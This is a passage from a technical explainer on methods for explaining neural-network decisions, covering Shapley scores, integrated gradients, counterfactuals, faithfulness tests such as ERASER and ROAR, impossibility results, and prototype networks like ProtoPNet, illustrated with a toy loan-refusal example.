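Under the capped sum, whichever warning sign comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing. Under the product, the first sign adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each sign comes first in one of the two orders, so every score is ½. For M inputs, the formula is

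φᵢ = sum over S of [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

S runs over all sets of inputs that leave out i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The value v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that once v is fixed, only Shapley scores satisfy three conditions: the scores add up to the difference between the output and the base value; a missing input gets 0; and if the network is changed so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination, that input's score does not fall. Integrated gradients also add up to the full difference but can divide it differently. For min(x₁, x₂) at the input (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients are 1 and 0, whereas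 Shapley scores are ½ and ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

The proof does not specify how to calculate v, and most networks cannot run with an input missing. The usual solution fills the gaps with values from background data, such as past customers, and averages the outputs. If half of these customers have neither warning sign and half have both, the base value for either function is ½, and the scores for the applicant at (1, 1) add up to ½ instead of 1.

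Correlated inputs make the choice harder. Suppose the network's output is simply x₁, with the same background data. Filling the gaps from randomly chosen customers gives scores of ½ for missed payments and 0 for debts. These scores describe the network correctly, but computing them means running it on people with exactly one warning sign, and the data contains no such people. Filling each gap only from customers who match the known inputs avoids such people, but it gives ¼ to each input, so the debts get credit although the network ignores them. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the matching version, then assume independent inputs to make the calculation practical. Sarpong and Commey report that researchers still disagree about which version to use. For someone who wants a faithful account of the network, crediting an ignored input seems the worse fault, but avoiding it means relying on the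 network's outputs for inputs unlike those in the data.

Exact Shapley scores need the value of every subset, which comes to more than a million values for 20 inputs. Kernel SHAP therefore samples subsets and fits a linear formula as LIME does, with weights of

(M − 1) / [C(M, s) × s × (M − s)]

where s is the number of inputs present and C(M, s) is the number of subsets of that size. The weight is infinite when all or none of the inputs are present, which forces the formula to match the output and the base value exactly. With every subset included, the fit yields the exact Shapley scores. With a sample, it is an estimate, and users should report the sample size. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) found that the scores changed significantly when LIME's usual kernel took the place of this one. Deep SHAP is faster because it passes approximate scores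 back through the layers, but it needs access to the network's interior.

### Equal scores for opposite functions

The scores for the applicant at (1, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0) are as follows.

| Method | Capped sum | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Single removals (occlusion) | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| LIME with r = 0.1 | 0.09 and 0.09 | 0.91 and 0.91 |
| LIME with r = 1 | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
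| Integrated gradients | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Shapley scores | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |

An applicant who learns that her debts contributed ½ cannot tell whether clearing them would help. If she reads the score as a prediction, she expects the output to fall by ½. It falls by 0 under the capped sum and by 1 under the product, so the agreement condition fails by ½ in opposite directions. Completeness guarantees agreement only when the whole input is replaced with the baseline.

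Dividing the credit differently wouldn't solve this, because no two scores can predict the effects of removing each sign alone and of removing both in either case. For the capped sum, the scores would have to be 0 and 0 to predict the single removals, but they would have to add up to 1 to predict the removal of both signs. For the product, they would have to be 1 and 1 to predict the single removals, but still add up to 1.

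A third number can distinguish the functions. The interaction between the inputs is

f(1, 1) − f(1, 0) − f(0, 1) + f(0, 0)

which is −1 for the capped sum, where the signs duplicate each other, and +1 for the product, where each needs the other. Sarpong and Commey describe extensions of Shapley scores and integrated gradients that score pairs of inputs in this spirit. The difficulty is the number of pairs: 100 inputs have 4,950 of them, too many for most readers.

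### Choosing a baseline

The scores depend on the baseline, which is what the user compares the input with. Sarpong and Commey keep the product and the input (1, 1) but change the baseline to (1, 0), an applicant with missed payments and no large debts. Integrated gradients now gives 0 to the missed payments and 1 to the debts, because the two applicants differ only in their debts. The earlier scores of ½ and ½ are equally correct for a comparison with an applicant who has neither sign. For the capped sum, the new baseline gives scores of 0 and 0, because the output is 1 for both applicants.

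For images, Sundararajan and colleagues recommended a completely black baseline because it contains no objects and usually gets a score near zero. But the formula multiplies each gradient by xᵢ − xᵢ′, so a black pixel always gets 0, even if the network recognises a black cat by its colour. Sarpong and Commey consider a baseline of zeros almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or average one. They cite research in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one could reverse the sign of most scores. An average can be strange too, since the average picture in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, is a uniform grey. Another option is to average the scores over many real baselines, which requires more computation.

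An unfamiliar baseline violates the validity condition because training has not prepared the network for it. Suppose a bank's baseline is a form full of zeros, and the network gives that form a refusal score of 0.3. For an applicant with a refusal score of 1.0, the input scores then add up to 0.7. Another network, equally accurate on real customers, might give the blank form 0.9, leaving only 0.1 to divide among the inputs. Completeness holds in both cases, but the total depends on how each network responds to a form that no customer would submit. Text has a similar problem. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the list of zeros they use in place of each word is not a valid input, though they argue that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers.

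Even when the baseline resembles the training data, removing features one at a time can produce inputs that do not. If every past customer had either both warning signs or neither, the capped sum and the product would fit the bank's records equally well. Removing one sign at a time tests the network at (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the two functions give opposite answers and the bank has no records. The resulting scores accurately reflect the network's output at those points, but the training data did not determine what that output would be.

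One remedy is to fill the gaps with realistic content from a generative model, but this adds a second network whose mistakes can affect the scores. Another is to mask inputs during training, as in Steerling-8B.

### Global surrogate models

To get an overview of the network, an auditor can fit a global surrogate, a readable model that imitates it across many inputs. She collects inputs, runs the network on them and trains a decision tree to predict the network's outputs instead of the correct answers. She then measures how often the tree and the network agree on inputs held out of the training, or, for numerical outputs, the average error. She also has to choose the inputs and the size of the tree. A larger tree usually imitates the network better but is harder to read.

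The measured fit is the only guarantee, and it holds only for inputs like those in the test. A tree with the single rule "refuse if the applicant has missed payments" matches the capped sum on three of the four combinations of warning signs, and is wrong for an applicant who has only debts. It also matches the product on three of the four, and is wrong for an applicant who has only missed payments. If all the customers in the test have both signs or neither, the tree agrees with both functions 100% of the time, even though it doesn't mention debts. A perfect fit therefore doesn't show that the network uses the tree's reasons.

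A tree can also agree with the network most of the time and still explain it poorly. If the network approves 90% of applicants, a tree that approves everybody agrees with it 90% of the time but explains none of the refusals. The auditor should report agreement separately for refusals and for any group of customers she plans to draw conclusions about. For a single applicant, she can at least check whether the tree and the network gave the same answer.

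### Counterfactual explanations

To find a counterfactual explanation, software searches for the changed input x* that minimises

distance(x, x*), subject to decision(x*) ≠ decision(x)

If a program has access to the network's gradients, it can adjust the inputs step by step until the decision flips. Without them, it can try many changes and keep the smallest one that flips the decision.

For the applicant at (1, 1), the search gives different results for the two functions. Under the product, removing either warning sign is enough, so there are two equally small counterfactuals, whereas under the capped sum she has to remove both. If she is told only about the debts under the product, she may not realise that dealing with the missed payments would also have worked. A user should therefore ask for several counterfactuals.

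When inputs can take intermediate values, the nearest counterfactual depends on how distance is measured. Suppose the warning signs range from 0 to 1 and the bank refuses any applicant whose output is 0.5 or more. If distance is the sum of the changes, the nearest counterfactual for the product lowers one input to just below 0.5. If distance is measured in a straight line, the nearest counterfactual lowers both inputs to about 0.7. With real data, the user must also decide how many dollars of debt count as much as one year of employment, and must exclude changes that nobody can make, such as becoming younger.

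A counterfactual is exactly true of the changed input it describes, and anyone who can run the network can verify it. It may not hold for other inputs, even nearby ones. The changed input may also be unlike the data the network was trained on. Tiny, carefully designed changes to an image can flip its label without any visible difference. Such changes satisfy the formula but are useless to a person as an explanation. The applicant may also follow a counterfactual and still be refused, for example if she pays off her debts from her savings, which changes another entry on the form.

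### Current use

All the scoring methods described here still appeared in the research literature in 2025 and 2026. Sarpong and Commey recommend them by type of model, drawing mainly on work up to the end of 2024, so their advice reflects what specialists find suitable, not how widely each method is used. For tables of data, they suggest Kernel SHAP and LIME, or, for models made of decision trees, TreeSHAP, which is exact and much faster. For convolutional image networks, they suggest Grad-CAM and HiResCAM for regions and integrated gradients for pixels. For text classifiers, their list includes integrated gradients and versions of relevance propagation adapted to transformers, the networks behind most language models. Researchers also continue to revise the methods. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025), for example, replaces the straight line in integrated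 gradients with another path.

Sarpong and Commey treat large language models as an open problem because the same prompt can produce different answers, gradients take a lot of computation in very large models, and it is unclear whether to score pieces of words, sentences or whole documents. Madsen and colleagues mask one token at a time in the input to Steerling-8B and record the fall in the output score. These removals are valid, but they have the same problem as the capped sum. If either of two words in a prompt would have been enough for the answer, both can score zero.

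## Testing whether input scores are faithful

Scoring methods measure different things, so a user has to check whether a method's scores are faithful enough for her question and network. The least demanding tests can only rule a method out. Others measure how well the scores predict the effects of changing the input, and the most demanding prove a statement about the network.

### Randomising the weights or the labels

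An explanation of a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways. First, they replaced an image network's weights with random values, layer by layer from last to first, and recomputed the saliency map after each step. Second, they trained a new network on images with shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of the labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a properly trained one. Adebayo and colleagues compared the maps by eye and with measures such as rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels by importance in the same order and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated.

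Gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed in both tests. Guided backpropagation, a gradient map that sets negative values to zero at each layer on the way back to the input, gave almost the same map for trained and random weights. So did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM heat map. Both resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that marks outlines in a picture without using a trained network. These maps can be convincing because the outline of a bird is a sensible thing to highlight, but they can't help anyone find a fault in the network.

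Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The shape of the bird stayed visible after several layers had random weights. The rank correlation stayed high when Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to zero almost at once when they included them. The shape persists largely because the method multiplies by the input, which gives every black pixel a score of 0 when the baseline is black. The shape of a white digit on a black background therefore survives any change to the network. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that without this multiplication, integrated gradients changed with the weights, as did every other method that left the gradients unmodified.

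The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the randomisation check as a necessary condition for any explanation method. Passing it isn't sufficient, because a program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would also pass. It would produce a different map for every network, even though the maps would be meaningless.

Failing the test may also be weaker evidence against a method than it appears. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can distort the comparison. If a picture contains only a digit, the maps of a trained network and a random one may both mark the digit because there is nothing else to mark. On tasks designed to avoid such effects, guided backpropagation did as well as plain gradients. Anyone checking a method should therefore run the test on their own network and data instead of relying on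 a published list of methods that passed.

### Removing the highlighted words

Suppose a network gives a film review a probability of 0.90 of being positive, and an explanation highlights the six most important words. The checker deletes those words and the probability falls to 0.35. She then runs the network on the six words alone and gets 0.80. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a collection of seven text datasets for testing explanations, define two measures for this:

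comprehensiveness = output for the full text − output without the highlighted words = 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55

sufficiency = output for the full text − output for the highlighted words alone = 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10

High comprehensiveness means the highlighted words influenced the output. A low sufficiency score is better, because it means the highlighted words alone nearly reproduce the output.

The two measures detect different faults. Suppose the explanation for the loan applicant with both warning signs names only her missed payments. If the bank's network computes the capped sum, both measures are 0, because the missed payments alone are enough for a refusal, but so are the debts that the explanation left out. If the network computes the product, both measures are 1, because removing the missed payments reverses the refusal, but the missed payments alone would not have caused it.

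When a method scores every word, the checker has to decide how many count as highlighted, so DeYoung and colleagues averaged the results for the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words. They also ran the test on words ranked at random, since deleting half of any review is likely to change the output. Their comprehensiveness results for three of the datasets were as follows.

| Task | LIME | Gradients | Attention | Random |
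|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 0.187 | 0.142 | 0.129 | 0.058 |
| Checking claims against sources | 0.212 | 0.059 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.437 | 0.180 | 0.105 | 0.081 |

LIME had the highest comprehensiveness on six of the seven datasets. This is partly expected, because LIME calculates its scores by deleting words and recording the effect, much as the test does.

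Researchers have proposed many other removal measures. Some compare the size of the scores with the size of the changes in the output, while others use only the order in which the scores rank the inputs. In *DeepFaith*, Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025) list ten and note that measures often give conflicting results. They try to resolve this by deriving an explanation that is best by all ten, but they assume that such an explanation exists.

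Removing only the missed payments leaves the capped sum unchanged, while removing both signs changes it by 1. The scores follow this pattern perfectly only if the missed payments get 0 and the debts get more than 0. Testing the debts in place of the missed payments requires the reverse, so no single set of scores can do perfectly on both tests. Guo and colleagues also trained a network to produce explanations using the same measures they later graded it on, so its high marks are weak evidence that its explanations are more faithful.

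### Removing pixels and retraining

Removal tests often violate the validity condition, because a text or picture with large gaps is unlike anything in the training data. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs, a network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained on photographs altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The remaining pixels evidently held most of the necessary information, so much of the original network's drop in accuracy came from testing it on pictures unlike those it was trained on.

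Their test, called Remove and Retrain (ROAR), builds on this finding:

1. Score the pixels of every training and test image with the method under test.
2. Replace a set share of the highest-scoring pixels in each image, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from random weights on the altered training images and measure its accuracy on the altered test images.
4. Repeat with other shares, and with pixels chosen at random for comparison.

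A good method should rank the informative pixels highest, so removing its top-ranked pixels should lower accuracy more than removing pixels at random. Hooker and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 16 inputs, of which only 4 carried information. They ranked the inputs in the worst possible order, with the 12 useless ones on top. When they removed inputs in that order without retraining the model, accuracy still fell quickly, which made the ranking look good. When they retrained the model, accuracy did not fall until they had removed all 12 useless inputs.

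On three large collections of photographs, gradients, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients did no better than random choice. SmoothGrad's averaging made the results worse. Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better than random. One squares the scores before averaging them, and the other, VarGrad, uses their variance. The study required 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained for each setting, so few users could repeat it on that scale.

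The main objection is that retraining produces a different network, as Hooker and colleagues acknowledge. *GANMEX* (2020) describes the result as more of an indicator of which features matter in the dataset. Suppose a bank's network relies on postal codes, but income would have predicted defaults equally well. A faithful method ranks the postal code first. A new network trained without postal codes learns to use income and is just as accurate, so the faithful method fails the test. Hooker and colleagues recommend removing larger and larger shares of the input, because accuracy should drop sharply once every copy of the information is gone. That drop would show that the data contained duplicate information, but not which copy the original network used.

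The positions of the missing pixels can also give the retrained network a cue to the answer, as *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out. If a method marks exactly the pixels that show a bird, removing them leaves a hole in the shape of a bird. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes a variant, Eval-X, that prepares a substitute network for gaps by masking each pixel at random half of the time during training, but the result still describes the substitute, not the network under examination. The problem disappears only if the network under examination was itself trained on masked inputs, as Steerling-8B was.

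### When methods disagree

Günther, Szabados and colleagues note in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (2025) that different explanation algorithms tend to give widely different results, citing Krishna and colleagues (2022). One way to measure how much two methods disagree on a single decision is to compare the five highest-scoring inputs from each. If the lists share two inputs, the overlap is 40%.

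Low overlap doesn't show that either method is wrong, as the scores for the capped sum illustrate, and guided backpropagation agrees well with an edge detector, so high overlap doesn't prove faithfulness. Picking the list that looks most reasonable would favor plausibility, so the checker should instead decide what she wants to know and choose an intervention that tests it.

A well-known dispute of this kind concerns attention weights, the amounts by which a network draws on each word. In 2019, Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*, and Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with *Attention is not not Explanation*. Much depends on what the weights are supposed to explain. A network with attention computes a weighted average of representations,

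a₁h₁ + a₂h₂ + …

where aᵢ is the weight on word i and hᵢ is the word's representation. Suppose "superb" and "excellent" have the same representation in a review. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 then give exactly the same average as weights of 0.1 and 0.9. A critic can say that the weights don't show which word the answer depended on. A defender can reply that the network did use 0.9 and 0.1 in its calculation, even if other weights would have worked. Both are right, but a user who asks for the reason behind an output usually wants to know what it depended on.

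DeYoung and colleagues found that attention was less faithful than gradients and LIME, with lower comprehensiveness on all seven datasets. They suggest that this is because earlier layers mix information between words. In the phrase "not good", the representation of "good" may already contain the negation, so a large weight on "good" doesn't mean that "good" alone mattered. Yet attention was the most plausible method on five of the seven datasets, meaning that it agreed best with the words that people had marked as evidence.

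Designers can avoid part of the problem with hard attention, in which one part of the network selects a few words and another part answers from those words alone. The reader then knows which words the second part received, but not why the first part selected them.

### What the scores cannot reveal

The removal tests evaluate a method only on the networks that people try. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked what a method can guarantee for every network in a large class. They considered a user who tries to infer from one input's score how changing that input would affect the output, for example whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's chance of getting a loan.

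The main theorem applies to methods whose scores add up to the full difference from the baseline (completeness) and are also linear. Linearity means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one per input, each input gets the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also needs two assumptions:

- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline includes values outside the range that the user is asking about.
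- The possible models include functions that behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these assumptions,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1.

Suppose the user wants to tell falling models from rising ones. Sensitivity is her chance of recognising a falling model, and specificity is her chance of recognising a rising one, each measured on the model that is hardest for her. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, and no rule based on the scores can guarantee a better result than guessing.

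A model with a single input shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 1. Completeness then fixes the score at f(1) − f(0). Model A is f(x) = x. Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 1.1 at x = 0.9, then falls as 2 − x. Both models equal 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input, so both scores are 1, but a slightly higher input raises the output of A and lowers the output of B. Model C is identical to A between 0.9 and 1.1 but equals 1 at the baseline. Its score is therefore 0, although small changes to the input affect its output exactly as they do in A. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

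Such mistakes could affect medical decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of eligibility rules for clinical trials. The study concluded that a rule had no effect on patients' survival if its Shapley value was close to zero, but Model C is a counterexample to that inference.

Scores might be more reliable for trained networks than for these invented functions, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, changed single inputs by up to 10% of their range, and checked whether the scores predicted the direction of the effect and which inputs had large effects. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some tables of data but not on others. On images, all the methods were close to guessing. The image tests concerned individual pixels,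 which few users would ask about, so they are weaker evidence about maps of whole regions.

The theorem leaves several possibilities open. For linear models, most scoring methods give the right answer. Plain gradients reliably show whether an input matters if the change is small enough. And a user can ignore the scores and run the network on many changed inputs. Suppose the output can change by at most L per unit of input, and the user tries n random changes of up to δ to one input. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that she can then detect an effect of size ε with a probability of

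1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

and with no false alarms. With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs are enough for a 92% chance. For ten inputs that can change together, the number rises to about 20,000. If L is 100, even a single input needs 575 runs for a 90% chance, and somebody first has to establish what L is.

### When a local explanation is informative

Günther and colleagues study the limits of explanations by measuring how much an explanation narrows down what the model could be. For example, a bank's training method could have produced various functions that give a certain applicant the same output. Some or all of these functions would also have the same explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if this second set is less complex than the first, as measured by Rademacher complexity, which reflects how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

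A gradient, for example, rules out every function with a different slope at the applicant's data. But a smooth function with the right slope there can take almost any values elsewhere, so the remaining functions can fit random labels as well as before. Günther and colleagues prove that gradients and counterfactual explanations are uninformative if the model could be any smooth function, and that SHAP is uninformative if it could be any decision tree. The explanations become informative when the model is known to be simple enough. Gradients require a model with limited slopes and curvature, counterfactuals require one with limited slopes, and SHAP requires a tree with few levels. A developer could also certify that an explanation holds throughout a region around the applicant's data.

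Günther and colleagues consider current local explanations "meaningless" without such additional information, and they doubt that these explanations would be appropriate under the European Union's AI Act. That goes too far for some purposes. An applicant who learns that the bank would have approved her with $1,000 less debt knows something true and useful about the model, even if she can't conclude anything about other applicants. The result matters more for an auditor who wants to draw general conclusions from a few explained decisions. Whoever controls the model can also make its post-hoc explanations misleading.

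### Testing a claim by running the model

A checker can test an explanation in words if it implies what the model would do with a different input. Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, automated this kind of test in a method called FAX. It is meant for systems in which a large language model runs tools such as SHAP and writes up the results for the user. The language model drafts an explanation and then checks it:

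1. It splits the draft into separate claims about the explained model.
2. It notes the evidence for each claim and picks out those that rest on unreliable tools or its own general knowledge.
3. It plans up to three tests for each of these, such as an edit to the input that should change the decision.
4. It runs the explained model on the edited inputs and marks each claim as corroborated, refuted or inconclusive.
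5. It rewrites the explanation, removing or correcting refuted claims and either omitting inconclusive ones or marking them as uncertain.

Kim and colleagues tried FAX on programs trained to play Crafter, a game about gathering resources and making tools. A draft explanation might be that the program made a stone pickaxe because it prioritized gathering iron. FAX can test this by removing the iron from the scene and running the program again. The explanation fails the test if the program still makes the pickaxe.

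In the faithfulness test, a language model used each finished explanation to make five predictions about what the program would do in edited scenes. These were then checked against what the program actually did. With FAX, 46% of the predictions were right on average, compared with 20% for the best competing system and 17% for FAX without the checking step. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without running any tests gave 18%, so rewriting alone didn't help. All the systems that used a language model scored at least 0.96 out of 1 for fluency, which again shows that fluency is a poor guide to faithfulness.

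Most of the predictions were still wrong with FAX. The comparison may also favour FAX, because the grading uses edited scenes much like those FAX uses to check its claims, and no competing system got the same number of extra runs without aiming them at particular claims. Kim and colleagues did not test whether people understood the programs better. FAX also uses about 38,700 tokens per question, compared with 14,900 without the checking.

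Predictions can be right for reasons unrelated to the explanation. On familiar datasets about diabetes, credit and reoffending, where guessing would score 0.5, FAX scored 0.70. A language model without any explanation tools scored 0.74, probably because it could guess how a typical model would treat such data. Changing one input at a time also has the same weakness as occlusion. Under the capped sum, removing only an applicant's missed payments would seem to refute the claim that they mattered, although they would have been enough by themselves. A careful checker would also remove the debts alone, and then the debts and missed payments together.

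### Conditions proved to fix the output

Edited inputs test only the changes that somebody thinks of trying. A sufficient explanation is a set of conditions proved to fix the network's output whatever else varies. Kolárik, Labbaf and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks*, define it as a condition φ that at least one input meets and for which

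for every possible input x, if φ(x) is true, the network assigns x to class c.

For the applicant with both warning signs, either "she has missed payments" or "she has large debts" is a sufficient explanation on its own under the capped sum. Under the product, only the two together are sufficient. Sufficient explanations therefore distinguish these functions, whereas integrated gradients and Shapley scores could not. They also guarantee much more than a good sufficiency score in a removal test, which measures only what happens when the other words are missing.

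To find such a condition, a program translates the network's weights and rules into logical formulas and adds the statement that the output is not class c. A solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of formulas, then checks whether any input values meet both φ and this statement. If it proves that none do, φ is sufficient. Many earlier methods start with every input fixed and free the inputs one at a time, keeping an input free whenever the proof still succeeds. A picture of 28 by 28 pixels can need 784 proofs, and the result depends on the order. Under the capped sum, freeing the missed payments first leaves the debts as the explanation, while freeing the debts first leaves the missed payments.

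These methods also set separate limits on each input. If the warning signs can take any value from 0 to 1 and the bank refuses at an output of 0.5 or more, the full condition for refusal under the capped sum is x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0.5, which separate limits can't express. A newer technique, Craig interpolation, derives a condition from a single proof, and that condition can include such relations between inputs.

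Each proof can still take a long time. A unit that replaces negative totals with zero is either active or inactive, and a solver may have to consider many combinations of these states. Fifty such units have more than a quadrillion combinations. In September 2026, Kolárik and colleagues proposed two ways to reduce the work. Their program can fix some units in the state they have for the input being explained, which makes the proof easier but may reduce the range of inputs that the explanation covers. It can also tell the solver which state to try first, without excluding any inputs. The program decides how to treat each unit by moving the input towards another class and checking which units change. They report that their method substantially outperformed earlier ones on pictures of digits and traffic signs, and that it could explain deep networks that earlier logical methods could not handle.

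The guarantee is more useful when its condition covers more inputs. An applicant's complete data is always a sufficient explanation, but she learns nothing from it. The conditions Kolárik and colleagues obtain are large and complex, and people need further software to simplify or draw them. Their proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round numbers. A proof must also cover every possible input, including pictures no camera would produce, so it may require conditions that would be unnecessary for realistic inputs.

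## Explaining a decision by comparison with past cases

Radiologists sometimes justify a diagnosis by comparing a suspicious shadow with scans of known tumours. Designers can build such comparisons into a network, so that it classifies a new image by its similarity to stored examples. With an ordinary network, researchers can search the training data for examples that resemble the new input, or for examples that led to the network's answer. The two searches can give different results, because an example can resemble the input without having affected the answer.

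### How ProtoPNet classifies an image

The networks that Rudin recommends for images follow a design she helped to create. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, and trained it to recognise 200 species of bird. It classifies a photograph in four steps:

1. A convolutional encoder turns the photograph into a grid of 7 by 7 positions. Each position has a representation of 128, 256 or 512 numbers.
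2. The network compares every position with every prototype. A prototype is a list of the same length that represents part of a training photograph, such as the head of a particular sparrow. Each species has ten.
3. For each prototype, the network keeps the highest similarity found anywhere in the grid.
4. The last layer multiplies these similarities by weights and adds them up to give each species a score.

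The similarity depends on the squared distance d², which is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of numbers:

similarity = log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)]

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, two identical lists have a similarity of about 9.2. The similarity falls to about 0.7 when d² is 1 and to 0.1 when d² is 10.

In one example from Chen and colleagues, a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker has a similarity of 6.499 to a prototype of the species' head and 4.392 to a prototype of its wing. Both prototypes have a weight of 1, so together they add 10.9 points to the species' score. The explanation shows each prototype as a patch of a training photograph, next to the matching patch of the new photograph.

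These comparisons produce the output, so the explanation meets the nativeness condition, but it doesn't show how the encoder computed a similarity of 6.499.

### How ProtoPNet learns its prototypes

Training begins with the encoder and the prototypes. Chen and colleagues fix the weights of the last layer at 1 between a prototype and its own species and at −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. They then adjust everything before that layer to minimise

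classification error + λ₁ × distance to own species − λ₂ × distance to other species

"Distance to own species" is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training photograph and any prototype of the correct species, averaged over all training photographs. "Distance to other species" is calculated the same way, but with the prototypes of all other species. Minimising the formula moves at least one patch of each photograph towards a prototype of its species and moves all its patches away from the prototypes of other species.

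At this point a prototype is only a list of numbers that may not match any real image. In the next stage, called projection, the program replaces each prototype with the nearest patch representation from the training photographs of the same species. Every prototype then corresponds to a real patch that a person can look at.

Projection can change the network's answers. Chen and colleagues prove that projection cannot change a correct answer if the prototypes move only slightly and the winning species is far enough ahead. With ten prototypes per species, the proof requires a lead of at least 13.9 points, so it covers only decisions with a wide margin.

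The last stage keeps the encoder and prototypes fixed and adjusts the final weights. A penalty pushes the weights linking each prototype to species other than its own towards zero. Without it, the network could rely heavily on reasons such as "this is a sparrow because it doesn't look like a woodpecker".

### Accuracy against ordinary networks

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with ordinary networks that had the same encoders and were trained on the same photographs, cropped to the bird. Percentage accuracy on new photographs was as follows.

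| Encoder | ProtoPNet | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below the ordinary network's, and it was higher with both of the older VGG encoders. Adding up the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, close to the best specialised systems of the time. The combined model still computes a weighted sum of similarities, but it starts with about 6,000 prototypes, so its full scoring sheet is three times as long as a single ProtoPNet's.

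These results support Rudin's view that a design can be readable without losing much accuracy, at least for telling apart similar kinds of bird or car. They are weaker evidence for other tasks. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on prototype networks from 2019 to 2025, still lists predictive performance among the reasons people prefer black boxes.

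### ProtoTree and PIP-Net

ProtoPNet gives every species its own prototypes even when several species share a feature, which produces many near-duplicates. ProtoTree, from 2021, shares prototypes between classes and replaces the final sum with a decision tree. At each branch, the network checks whether a prototype is present in the image, and the result determines the next branch. A user can follow one path instead of reading a long list of similarities. The path also shows which absent features mattered, which a list of the best matches would leave out.

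PIP-Net, from 2023, also shares prototypes but keeps the weighted sum. *Personalized Interpretability* (Michalski, Wróbel and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. At each position in the grid, the network divides a total of 1 among all the prototypes, and training encourages it to give nearly all of it to one prototype. It then takes each prototype's highest share anywhere in the image. The final weights cannot be negative, so a prototype can raise a class's score but never lower it. If no prototype matches, all the scores stay near zero and the network can decline to answer.

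PIP-Net illustrates each prototype with the ten training patches that match it best, which show its meaning better than a single patch would. For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest score from anywhere in the picture, so it cannot count. A picture with two wheels gets the same score for "wheel" as a picture with one.

### One prototype, opposite decisions

Prototype networks usually have too many prototypes to show, so an explanation lists only those most similar to the image. Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, use a small example to show what this can hide. A network with five prototypes has to distinguish emperor penguins from royal penguins. The table gives the weights of its last layer and each prototype's similarity to two images, A and B.

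| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Image A | Image B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crest | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For image A, the scores are

emperor: 10 × 1 + 10 × 3 + 7 × 1 = 47

royal: 5 × 1 + 10 × 8 + 15 × 2 = 115

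so the network answers "royal penguin". For image B, the royal score is still 115, but the emperor score rises to 10 × 6 + 10 × 7 + 7 × 1 = 137, and the network answers "emperor penguin".

An explanation that shows only the best match is the same for both images, a royal beak with a similarity of 8. This looks like a good reason for the decision on image A, where the beak supplies 80 of the 115 points for "royal". But image B is classified as the other species despite having the same match. The explanation reports the beak's contribution correctly but leaves out the evidence for the other species.

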